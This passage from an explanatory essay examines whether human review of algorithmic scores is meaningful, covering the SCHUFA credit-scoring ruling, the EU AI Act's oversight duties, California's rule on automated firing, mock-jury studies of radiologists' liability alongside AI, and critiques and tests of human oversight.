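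Matheson describes a gap in borrowers' protection that the court wanted to close. SCHUFA could have refused to explain a score by arguing that it had made no decision, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain the score itself.

The court's answer, which Mondaq quotes, leaves open how strongly a bank has to draw on a score. Whether it covers a reviewer who agrees with a tool 99% of the time depends on where she disagrees. In an invented example, two loan officers each decide 1,000 applications and disagree with the score ten times, always by approving someone with a low score.

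| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a low score | 20 | 500 |
| Low scorers approved anyway | 10 | 10 |
| Overall agreement with the score | 99% | 99% |
| Low scores that led to refusal | 50% | 98% |

Officer A refuses only half of the people with low scores, so it would be hard to say that the score decides their applications. Officer B looks much more like the bank in SCHUFA. An organisation that wants to know whether its scores are deciding cases should therefore count how often an adverse score leads to an adverse decision.

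Even 98% doesn't prove that the score influenced Officer B, because she might have refused the same people without it. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it. If Officer B recorded her own view before looking at each score, she would have evidence that she hadn't simply followed it. Employers therefore have a legal reason to adopt this practice, which also made people more accurate in Green and Chen's experiment. Her record might not be enough, though, because the pattern of refusals was enough to persuade the court in SCHUFA.

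The ruling also makes a scoring company's legal position depend on how its customers' staff behave. The ruling matters most directly to lenders, employers and hospitals. Police and criminal courts handle personal data under a separate EU directive.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made with too little human involvement, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the oversight itself. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric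 data such as faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* incorporates the law's changes as of 27 July 2026.

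*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Developers must make awareness of the bias possible, for example with an on-screen warning, but they don't control all its causes, such as whether a caseworker has enough time to open the file. The Act requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with two minutes per file arguably lacks that support, although the Act sets no minimum review time.

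Awareness is also a modest goal, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still be swayed by it. Officer B could define the term perfectly and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from errors planted in a chatbot's answers.

### California's rule on firing people

California's newest rule, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will apply to employers, including public ones, from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

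The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies a worker as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds from the worker's file that he was on protected leave, the employer can't use the output against him.

But the statute also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision using only the data behind the output. Suppose a system gives a warehouse worker a low score because he packs fewer boxes than his colleagues. The packing records would confirm the lower count. They wouldn't show that he spends half of each shift training new staff, and the statute doesn't require the reviewer to look further.

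The worker can ask for a description of his data that the system used. In an enforcement case, if the evidence shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the output or followed the rules. This helps the worker a good deal, because he can't see how much the score counted. But the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers have good reason to describe every score as one factor among several, as the judge in Loomis successfully did. The penalty is only $500 per violation, although the state can also ask a court for punitive damages.

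The law covers much less than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have applied to hiring, evaluations and promotions, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Some of those decisions already fall under the state privacy agency's rules, which Fisher Phillips says include notice, access and opt-out requirements. Another new Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

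### Who pays when the reviewer is wrong

If COMPAS overstated Loomis's risk, he bore the consequences, because American judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings. Doctors have no such immunity, and researchers have used mock juries to study how AI affects doctors' liability.

In a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein, 1,334 American adults acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The five versions of the story differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study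 finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it, Penn State reports. But the medical podcast Code & Cure notes that agreement gave radiologists little protection when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Following a tool therefore seems safer mainly because jurors added blame for overriding a correct one.

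A radiologist who doubts a flag therefore has a reason to accept it anyway. If the flag is false, the patient may only need another scan. The study didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and caused serious harm through needless treatment.

Jurors were less severe when they knew the AI's error rate, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses the 95 false alarms and one real bleed has made the correct decision on 99 scans. A jury would hear about the one mistake, and might assume she had ignored a clear warning unless someone explained how often the flags were false.

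A 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, found that how the radiologist worked with the AI also mattered. The radiologist again missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if there had been two reviews. The second review hadn't helped the patient, so jurors seem to have treated it as a sign of care. This is close to the standard of a defensible decision in probation. A hospital could adopt double reading just to look careful, but double reading should also reduce anchoring on the AI's result if the first reading comes before that result.

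The cases were invented, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes. Still, the results suggest that the clinicians who feared being sued over an unanswered suicide flag had reason to. Jurors might be more forgiving of an unanswered suicide flag, which gives only a probability, than of a missed bleed that was visible on the scan.

### Can oversight rules do what they promise?

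Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do more harm than good. He thought people mostly can't do what the rules require, such as noticing when a tool is wrong. He also argued that the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool, and that when the tool fails, the front-line worker takes the blame instead of whoever chose it. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

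Several of these rules fit his description. In Loomis, the court accepted a secret formula partly because it expected judges to use their discretion and read the warnings. In California, the notice to a dismissed worker will state that a human corroborated the output, however long the review took.

The best reply to Green is that regulators can test oversight instead of assuming it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. A checklist might cover whether the software has an override button and whether staff have been trained, and Officer B's employer could easily pass it. In an experiment, a tester might give her 100 old applications, including 20 with scores the tester knows to be wrong, and count how many of the 20 she catches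 and how many sound scores she rejects. If she caught only three, her employer could hardly claim that she was overseeing the tool.

She would also need to take the test under her normal workload. A caseworker who gets 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, she can do only 16, and the agency needs two and a half times as many staff. Otherwise it has to select the cases that most need a person's attention and say openly that nobody is really reviewing the rest.

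Children in the Colorado hotline trial seem to have been safer when teams could see the score, which is good evidence against Green's claim that people can't do this work. But we know this only because the county agreed to a randomised trial, the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. His demand is harder to meet in the courts, where a regulator can't easily slip false scores into a judge's cases.
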